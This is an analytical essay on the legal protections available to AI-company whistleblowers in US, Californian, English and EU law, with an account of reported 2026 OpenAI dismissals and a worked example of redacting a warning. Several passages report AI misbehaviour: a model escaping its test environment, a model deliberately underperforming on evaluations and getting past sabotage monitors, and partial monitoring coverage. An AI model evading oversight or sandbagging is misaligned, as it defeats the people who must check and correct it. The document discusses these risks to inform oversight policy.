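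The National Labor Relations Act also gives little protection to complaints about a product. During a contract dispute with their station, television technicians handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and didn't mention the dispute. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. AI testers who complain together about working through the night are therefore better protected than testers who complain that the model is dangerous, although the public has more reason to care about the danger.

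Two California statutes limit employers' power to forbid disclosure. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code stops employers from forbidding employees to disclose information about working conditions, but it doesn't allow employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. Section 12964.5 of the Government Code stops employers from using employment terms or separation agreements to silence people about "unlawful acts in the workplace", including conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful. Legislators were thinking mainly of harassment and discrimination, but the wording is broader.

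SB 53 may have made the second statute more useful to AI employees, because it requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that skips a test its framework requires may now be breaking the law, while in 2024 it would usually have been breaking only a promise. The company could plausibly reply that skipping a test isn't an act "in the workplace".

In the English case *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing how it treated its customers, and the clerk replied that it had been defrauding them. The judge said that a duty of confidence doesn't prevent the disclosure of "iniquity", meaning serious wrongdoing. Later judges broadened this into a public interest defence, but the employee usually has to tell someone with a proper reason to know, and a journalist doesn't always qualify.

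The facts of one of those later cases, *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), resemble a warning about an AI test. Lion made a device that the police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. Two former employees gave the press internal documents that raised doubts about its accuracy. The Court of Appeal accepted that the documents were confidential and did not find that Lion had done anything wrong. It still allowed publication, because an inaccurate device could lead to the conviction of innocent drivers. An employee of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could make a similar argument about a model that had failed a safety test. This is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence, but it doesn't by itself prevent a dismissal.

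The table applies these rules to four governance facts. The entries are estimates, because the rules come from disputes about other subjects.

| Governance fact | SEC rule | Labor Relations Act | California statutes | English principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published framework required | If it misled investors | Probably not | Probably | If the danger was serious |
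| Executives overruled the safety team | Rarely | If the complaint is about the treatment of staff | Probably not | If the danger was serious |
| Testers worked nights to meet a shortened schedule | Rarely | If they complain together | Yes | Probably not |
| The company broke a promise to fund safety research | If it misled investors | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Disclosing that executives overruled a safety objection has the weakest legal protection in the United States. Executives can usually ignore their own safety team without breaking any law, so rules that protect only reports of unlawful conduct don't cover the disclosure. An employee has a stronger case if the decision also involved something else, such as a breach of the company's published framework.

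American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract because it conflicts with public policy. Bullock and Arnold think there is "some chance" that this would defeat a claim against a genuine whistleblower, so someone deciding whether to speak can't rely on it. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 that would prevent contracts from waiving the protections it creates. The bill would cover reports of serious danger even if nobody had broken a law, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

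### OpenAI's exit terms and present policy

In May 2024, the public learned of the promise not to criticise OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The company had been pressing other departing employees to accept the same terms or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. According to AIWI, it later removed them from new contracts and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the agency.

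These changes ended most of the promises not to criticise, but the duty to keep information confidential remained. In a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January, OpenAI (2026) said employees may report any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in the process for launching a model, so governance facts are among the things the company says it wants to hear.

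OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and says employees are "always free" to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. These authorities include regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, but not outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells an evaluator something confidential therefore has to rely on the company's permission rather than on this part of the policy.

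OpenAI (2026) wrote in a post announcing the revision that it distinguishes between raising concerns and "revealing company trade secrets". Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. OpenAI justified this restriction by citing the technology's importance for national security rather than the harm competitors could do.

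The post mentions only trade secrets, but the policy's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", under the heading of confidential information. The policy protects an employee's good-faith report to California's attorney general that OpenAI skipped a required test. But if the employee tells a journalist the same thing without permission, OpenAI can treat it as misconduct, even if no court would call the fact a trade secret.

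OpenAI directly discusses public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union. It explains there that EU law may protect employees who go to the media if an earlier report got no proper response or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI gives no equivalent guidance about the press to an employee in San Francisco who finds that a dangerous launch is two days away.

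AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published by January 2026, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no binding language that would let employees enforce the ban on retaliation beyond their existing statutory rights, and no way to appeal the outcome of a report. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

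AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. An employee therefore can't assume an internal report is safe. The figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, though, because most employees probably complain to their employer first.

### The dismissals of October 2026

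The best-known recent case of an AI company punishing staff over information is the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak worked on monitoring models' reasoning and had helped find out why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. He was also METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also took part in that investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

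Korbak and Balesni therefore needed to speak to outsiders for their work, and at least Korbak knew facts close to the technical core. He knew why Astra's reasoning had changed, which is a typical overlap case. This made a harmful disclosure possible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

OpenAI first said it had fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. Its later statements added general points but no detail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes a spokesperson describing a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees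 question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The company also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work on safety. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. On 9 October OpenAI publicly called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust".

The researchers had published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies the day before. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that their dismissal left other employees unsure what was allowed. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, because the company had never done anything similar. They also denied being the source of the leak about Astra's design, and said the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree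 on limits.

The three give different accounts of the reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. By his account, it did not specify what he had said or when, and it put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job."

Balesni thought OpenAI's complaint about his contacts with outside safety organisations implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he talked to board members and senior executives about his work on the agreement between companies, and kept his managers informed.

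Wang, whose account does not involve evaluators, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

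If Wang is right about the reason, "mishandling sensitive information" covers reading a message inside the company as well as telling something to an outsider. In that case, only one or two of the three people might have leaked model designs, or none of them. OpenAI has described their conduct collectively, so the public can't tell which accusation applies to whom.

### METR's part in the dispute

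OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact. Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. Koch leads AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer.

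The two actions may be consistent. A company can give an evaluator wide access and still require particular people to approve what the evaluator receives. A hospital that lets inspectors read patients' records would probably still object if a nurse sent them extra records from a private phone. But the comparison helps OpenAI only if its rules were clear when Korbak was talking to METR, and the researchers say they weren't.

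Forlini reports that OpenAI told Fortune about a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of his dismissal, unless the company told him one reason and had others. METR, which could probably say whether Korbak had sent it anything unexpected, declined to comment to NPR. But it may owe OpenAI confidentiality, and it depends on AI companies for access, so its silence doesn't support either side.

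The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's access. They asked the company to keep its promise to evaluators, avoid making models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. If the rules were clear, employees could follow them and the company could cite the one that somebody had broken.

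### Two meanings of "sensitive"

The public argument has been about "sensitive" information, and few statements on either side mention trade secrets. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Both statements could be true, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Suppose a company records in an internal document that a new training method made a model's reasoning 30% less useful for monitoring, and that it will release the model in March. A researcher who wants other companies to agree on a limit leaves out the method and the date, and shares only that an unreleased model's reasoning is 30% less useful for monitoring. The researcher might honestly believe that nothing sensitive is left, because a rival can't copy the method or plan around the launch. But the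 company has not published the figure, so it would probably still be confidential under the company's contract and policy.

The two sides could agree about everything in that document and still disagree about whether the researcher had mishandled it, because one would judge by what a reader could do with the information and the other by who had authorised its release. The company would have to explain what the 30% figure was worth to a rival if it made a trade secret claim, but not if it dismissed the researcher.

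Balesni's own denial, "I never shared company IP," also refers to a particular kind of information, since intellectual property is a narrower category than confidential information. The difference may mean nothing, because people rarely choose words that carefully in a social media post. The three have also denied more broadly ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean unauthorised sharing, since Korbak's job was to help METR investigate an incident using records that were not public.

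The letter mentions another rumour, that somebody had shared a memo meant for the board. The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. If the memo exists, it could contain governance facts, technical information or both.

A similar disagreement followed Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024. The company accused him of leaking information, and he replied that the document in question contained only information that was already public. thezvi warned at the time that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. Outsiders have not been given the documents they would need to judge either dispute.

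### Signal messages and questions from Congress

More specific allegations emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspicions that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time and had publicly criticised Astra's design.

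Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Many people use them routinely for privacy, and safety researchers have professional reasons to worry about hackers. But someone passing on secrets would probably use them too. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed the suspicion, unless a participant kept a copy.

The choice of app may also matter by itself. OpenAI's policy lists the use of unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. If Signal was unapproved, OpenAI could have objected to the chats without knowing their contents. That complaint would be about how the researchers handled information rather than what they revealed, which would fit the company's emphasis on procedures. However, OpenAI has not publicly given this as its reason.

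The dismissals came after the arrest of another OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met, Free Press Journal reports. The arrest may help explain why the company was worried about leaks, but it isn't evidence against the three researchers.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers to the letter's 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that the members also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Taken literally, that promise would cover overlap cases as well as governance facts, and a company could hardly make it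 without an exception for the technical core.

The lawmakers asked about most of what outsiders would need to know to judge the dispute. The public has not seen the materials that Balesni edited, Korbak's messages to METR or the policies in force when he sent them. It is therefore unclear whether a rival could have used anything the researchers shared, whether OpenAI had authorised them to share it, and whether the company would have treated employees with other views the same way. According to Bot Mutiny, all three researchers had posted publicly in September about slowing AI development or about safety. That timing fits their suspicion of retaliation but doesn't prove retaliation. 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for slower development that used Wang's term "pacing", and the company evidently did not dismiss them all.

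The legal limits on confidentiality clauses might not help the three researchers much. They spoke to METR rather than the SEC, and they describe the conversations as ordinary work, not as reports of unlawful acts or complaints about working conditions. Their better argument is that OpenAI had authorised the conversations, so they broke no promise of confidentiality. This would be a strong defence if the company sued them for breach of contract. It would help less in challenging their dismissal, because an at-will employer can legally fire someone over a mistaken belief about what they did. The researchers would have to show that OpenAI's real reason was one the law forbids, and the company could defend itself without claiming that they had revealed a trade secret.

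## Who may lawfully receive a warning that contains a trade secret?

Whether someone may lawfully disclose a trade secret often depends more on who receives it than on what the secret is. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. If he had instead confidentially reported a suspected breach of the law to a state prosecutor, a federal statute would have protected him from a trade secret lawsuit, even if his report had described how OpenAI built Astra.

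The rules differ between federal, Californian and European law. What follows describes the law in late 2026 and is not legal advice.

### The federal immunity

The main American rule is section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which Congress added in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Someone who discloses a trade secret under its conditions is not criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law.

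Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer finds that the company skipped a test its published framework required. The test mattered because a secret training method had made the new model better at deceiving its overseers. The researcher wants to report both facts, but reporting the second would probably reveal a trade secret.

The researcher must disclose the secret in confidence. A private letter to a prosecutor would qualify, but testimony at an open hearing would not, even though legislators are officials. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher due to appear before the New York City Council, could not have relied on the immunity for any trade secret he revealed in public testimony.

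The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The official doesn't need authority over the violation. Before 2016 the law exempted only reports to a government body with that authority, but Congress dropped the condition. The disclosure may also reach an official "indirectly". An insider might argue that this covers a secret passed on by an evaluator such as METR, but the statute doesn't define the word, so relying on that argument would be risky.

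The purpose of the disclosure must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who sends the same file to a newspaper plainly has another purpose. It is less clear how a court would treat a researcher who reports a violation and also campaigns for slower AI development. The company would probably argue that the report was part of the campaign.

Finally, the researcher must suspect a violation of law, not just a danger. A suspicion that turns out to be wrong can still qualify. The suspected violation can also be of state law, so the immunity can cover a report that a developer broke SB 53 by skipping a test its framework required. California has in effect expanded the federal immunity, but the immunity would usually still not cover a report that executives overruled the safety team.

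An insider may also include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

Even when an insider meets every condition, the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so it does not by its terms stop the company from suing for breach of contract or dismissing the employee. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access. A researcher who was entitled to open a document may describe it, but the immunity doesn't protect a researcher who used a colleague's password to open it.

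Employers must include the immunity, or a reference to a policy on reporting violations, in any contract that governs trade secrets or confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from an employee who got no notice. The same rule applies to contractors and consultants.

### People and dangers outside the immunity

The federal list of recipients does not include journalists, the general public or independent evaluators, however expert or discreet the evaluators are. A county prosecutor is on the list as a government official, while an independent evaluator such as METR is not, even though it may understand a training method far better. The list also covers staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, but not their counterparts at the UK's AI Security Institute, who work for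 a foreign government.

This seems a poor fit for technical dangers. Congress was thinking of illegal conduct, which prosecutors and regulators are used to judging. But if a new method makes a model's reasoning unreadable, an evaluator is one of the few outsiders who could judge how much that matters.

Someone who tells a journalist a trade secret is unlikely to go to prison. The federal crime of trade secret theft requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and prosecutors would struggle to prove this against a person who only wanted to warn the public. A civil claim doesn't require that intent, so a lawsuit is more likely.

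### How courts have applied it

The first reported decision on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus*, came in December 2016 and went against the employee. Loftus had taken documents from his employer, the insurer Unum, which sued him and asked the court to order him to return them. Seyfarth's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) recounts that Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims because he had given the documents to his attorney to report and investigate a violation of law.

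The federal court in Massachusetts refused, holding that a defendant must present evidence to justify the immunity. Loftus did not deny that he had taken the documents without permission or that they contained trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *DTSA Immunity*. The court observed that he had not filed a lawsuit against Unum, and that it could not readily tell what unlawful conduct he meant to report.

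An employee with a good claim to immunity may have to go through months of litigation before a judge will consider the evidence for it. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge mostly looks at the complaint. The company writes the complaint and is unlikely to describe its own suspected crime in it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) objects that this defeats the purpose of the immunity, which was to spare whistleblowers "the expense and strain of defending a trade secret lawsuit". The objection is persuasive about the purpose, but the statute doesn't set out any procedure for deciding early whether an employee qualifies. A judge who accepted an employee's bare assertion would also protect people who invent a violation after getting caught.

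An employee first won immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act in March 2018, in a federal court in Pennsylvania. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer counterclaimed that she had kept trade secrets and disclosed some of them to her attorney. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* reports that she made the disclosure under a court order and that the court found it consistent with the immunity. The Arizona Banker (2019), which calls the case *Christian*, adds that her lawyers then handed over the documents during the exchange of evidence. The court dismissed the counterclaim.

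The two rulings are compatible because the manager's pending lawsuit showed what violations she alleged and why her lawyer needed the documents, while Loftus had neither filed a case nor explained his suspicion in any detail. An early review, Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*, found only these two reported cases directly about the immunity. Both involved disclosures to an employee's own attorney, so neither addressed what happens when someone gives a regulator a trade secret about a dangerous product.

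*Loftus* suggests that the researcher with the skipped test would have a stronger claim with a two-page memo than with a copy of the whole training repository. The memo would show a specific suspicion if it named the test, quoted the framework and explained why the training method matters. Copying the repository would look more like what Loftus did, and the researcher would have to explain why a prosecutor needed all of it.

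### Whom SB 53 protects

Immunity from a trade secret claim doesn't protect an employee from being fired. In California, that protection comes from the state's general whistleblower law and SB 53's additions to it.

Under the general law, an employer may not retaliate against any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. An engineer in any department can therefore report that a large frontier developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework, making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or failing to disclose a critical safety incident in time. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law think tank LawAI, considers this the Act's major success.

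Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 created, goes further for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, they may report it even if nobody has broken a law. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish them for such a report or enforce a contract that prevents it.

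It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI points out that a critical safety incident includes some thefts of model weights, so on a broad reading anyone who works on information security might qualify. On a narrow reading, only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks would. The law excludes contractors on either reading, unless a court treats a long-term contractor as an employee. Companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so this leaves out people well placed to notice a danger. Outside evaluators also get no protection.

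### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model likely to cause hundreds of deaths, each in a separate incident, might therefore not pose a catastrophic risk.

The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large. A safety researcher could therefore lack this protection if they feared that criminals would use a model to shut down hospitals, but have it if they feared that the model would do so unprompted.

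An overlap case such as recurrent depth is harder to classify. A covered employee could argue that making a model's reasoning less readable increases the risk that the model will evade control. The company could reply that weaker monitoring is not itself a specific and substantial danger. Both positions are reasonable, and an employee can't know which a judge would accept. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* similarly warns that the limits on covered employees and reportable harms may deter people with reasonable concerns.

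SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation. If such a report includes a trade secret, California protects the employee from dismissal and from a contract claim, while the company could still try to sue for misappropriation under federal law. The employee would have a good argument that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, though the text of neither statute settles the point.

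### Using the Californian channels

Large frontier developers must provide a way for covered employees to raise these concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

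The anonymous internal channel is valuable because it can take a warning past the managers who rejected it, and directors can ask for technical details that an outsider could not. But LawAI doubts that employees will stay anonymous, since few people may know a given fact and the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the author. The law is also inconsistent about what an employee must believe, requiring only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who acts on an honest hunch could use the channel correctly and still lose their job if the company identifies them.

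An employee who sues over retaliation has a fairly favourable burden of proof. They must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence.

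The state's penalties for retaliation are small for a large frontier developer, which has annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee's claim for damages is likely to be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

A lawful recipient may also be unable to do much. The attorney general can enforce SB 53, but LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law. SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and the term may not include members of Congress. The law also does not explicitly protect a warning to the public, even if the danger is imminent and the official who received the report has done nothing.

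### The federal bill

Congress has considered a broader rule since 15 May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five co-sponsors. According to the bill's official record (2025), the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups later wrote to that committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

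The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a superior in the company. A worker who proved retaliation would get their job back, with double back pay and compensation for other losses.

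Sayidali and colleagues support the bill and argue that its standard of danger is neither new nor extreme. Federal law has used similar words for decades to protect government employees, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee's report to the government, but the bill plausibly would have.

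The bill doesn't mention trade secrets, so it's unclear whether it protects a warning that contains one. It protects any "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret is lawful only under the 2016 immunity, and so only when reporting a suspected violation of law. The employee could answer that the bill defines a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation". Legislators could settle this by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to any disclosure the bill protects.

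In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Neither step made the whistleblower amendment law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has its own section on whistleblowers. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

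### Public warnings in the European Union

European law comes closer to allowing a trade secret in a public warning. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Unlike the American immunity, this exception doesn't list permitted recipients, so it can cover a disclosure to a newspaper. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" also seem to include some conduct that breaks no law, though it is unclear whether overruling a safety team would qualify. Article 5 also protects freedom of expression, including media freedom, and disclosures that workers need to make to their representatives.

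Article 5 is a defence to a trade secret claim and doesn't by itself prevent a dismissal. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects people from retaliation. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 has no comparable protection for families, which may matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

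The Whistleblower Directive applies only to breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that Act from August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee in Paris who learned that a company had skipped its evaluations could report this to the authorities with protection from retaliation.

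The employee may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, which usually means three months. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to think the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They may also go public at once if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little. If the employee meets these conditions, the disclosure is lawful even if it contains a trade secret.

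The employee must still have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employee might need to name the kind of training method to explain why a skipped evaluation was dangerous, but would almost certainly not need to post the code that implements it. These rules give little protection to the many AI researchers who work in San Francisco under American contracts, or to those in London, since Britain has left the EU.

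### Recipients and contents

The table below applies the American rules to a covered employee of a large frontier developer in California. Except in the third row, the employee suspects a violation of law and reports it in confidence where possible. "Technical core" means material such as code or a full training recipe, in more detail than the warning needs. "Protected" means the company should lose a lawsuit over the disclosure, and "unprotected" means the employee has no clear exception to rely on. The entries are estimates because courts have decided few cases.

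| Recipient | Governance fact | Overlap case | Technical core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Regulator, suspected violation | Protected | Protected | Unsettled |
| Regulator, catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Unsettled | Unprotected |
| Employee's lawyer | Protected | Protected | Unsettled |
| Independent evaluator | Unsettled | Unprotected | Unprotected |
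| Journalist | Unsettled | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Public | Unsettled | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The board's row is the simplest because the directors act for the company, which owns the secret. An employee who emailed the recipe to a director's personal account might still break a security rule. The entries for evaluators apply when the company has not authorised the disclosure. If it has, as OpenAI did for parts of METR's investigation, the employee doesn't need an exception.

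The governance entries for evaluators, journalists and the public are unsettled because a trade secret claim over a skipped test would probably fail, but a breach of contract claim might succeed. In the EU, some overlap cases listed as unprotected would be protected if the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the AI Act and met the conditions for going public.

When the recipient is a regulator or a lawyer and the employee suspects a violation, adding an overlap fact doesn't change the entry. The employee can include the training method if it helps explain the danger, and let the recipient decide what to do with it. Giving the same fact to a journalist makes the company's case much stronger, and shifts the dispute from whether the company may hide its conduct to whether the employee gave away its technology.

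An insider who wants to warn the public therefore has the most to gain from separating the trade secrets from the rest of the warning. The researcher who knows about the skipped test could tell the attorney general about both the test and the training method, and tell a journalist only that the company skipped a test its framework required. The public warning would be weaker because it wouldn't explain why the test mattered, and the researcher might still face a contract claim. But the attorney general would have the full account and could demand the company's records to check it.

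## How would a warning be sorted line by line?

A real warning would usually contain more than one governance fact and one technical fact. The company, model and figures in the following example are fictional. An employee has drafted the warning for a journalist a few weeks before the company releases a new model.

1. The company did not run the biological weapons evaluation that its published framework requires.
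2. The head of safety objected to the release, and executives overruled the objection.
3. Executives cut testing from six weeks to nine days.
4. The company publicly promised outside testers a month with every new model, and gave them no access to this one.
5. Nobody told the board that the model had failed a test for deception.
6. The company monitored only 40% of test runs.
7. The model's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's.
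8. The cause is recurrent depth, which the company added to the architecture.
9. A new reward recipe, given here in full, taught the model to produce deceptive answers.
10. The data mix was as follows, source by source.
11. The launch is on 14 April.
12. A hole in a named server, which nobody has repaired, lets outsiders reach the model's weights.

The employee can ask five questions about each statement. Does the warning need it? Could a rival use it? Does it give away something else, such as a schedule or a colleague's identity? Could it help someone do harm? Would a less specific version be enough? Only the question about rivals resembles the legal test for a trade secret.

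| Statement | Needed? | Useful to a rival? | Gives away something else? | Dangerous detail? | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skipped evaluation | Yes | No | No | No | Keep |
| 2. Overruled objection | Yes | No | A colleague's identity | No | Keep, after asking the colleague |
| 3. Nine days of testing | Yes | Barely | Part of the schedule | No | Keep, without dates |
| 4. Broken pledge | Yes | No | No | No | Keep |
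| 5. Uninformed board | Yes | Barely | A fault in the model | No | Keep |
| 6. 40% monitoring | Yes | No | A gap in security | Possibly | Keep the figure, omit which runs |
| 7. Less readable reasoning | Yes | Barely | A hint of a new method | No | Keep, and add the size |
| 8. Recurrent depth | Partly | Yes | Part of the design | No | "A deliberate design change" |
| 9. Reward recipe | Only its effect | Yes | A failed method | Yes | "A change to the rewards" |
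| 10. Data mix | No | Yes | Possible suppliers | No | Cut |
| 11. Launch date | Only the urgency | Until the launch | Marketing plans | No | "Within weeks" |
| 12. Security hole | Only its existence | Not lawfully | A target for thieves | Yes | Say that it exists |

### Testing, monitoring and the board

The first seven statements reveal no method. The skipped evaluation and the broken pledge are the easiest to keep in the warning because the framework and the pledge are already public. The employee should name both exactly, so that a journalist can ask the company a yes-or-no question.

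Mentioning the overruled objection could expose the head of safety, because the company might suspect them of being the source. Writing "senior safety staff" instead would hide little if everyone knows who leads the team. The employee can mention the nine days if they leave out the start date, which could help a rival estimate the launch date. Competitors could use the failed test as a sales argument, but the complaint about the board makes little sense without it.

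The 40% figure is harder to judge. When OpenAI released Astra, it listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among its internal precautions, meaning it monitors everything a model does in a run. A company that can advertise 100% monitoring without losing a trade secret would struggle to explain why the 40% figure is one. But a list of the unmonitored runs would help an intruder or a dishonest employee avoid notice. The employee writing the warning should therefore omit the list and say what made the gap dangerous, for example that some unmonitored runs gave the model internet access. Two OpenAI employees made a similar complaint in a New York Times report, reprinted by The Straits Times, without explaining how the models worked.

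The statement about the model's reasoning is too vague as drafted. OpenAI's overview of Astra shows how much detail a company can give without describing a method. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text. The employee could similarly report that a monitor reading the new model's reasoning catches 55% of planted misbehaviour, down from 80% for the previous model.

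### The architecture and the reward recipe
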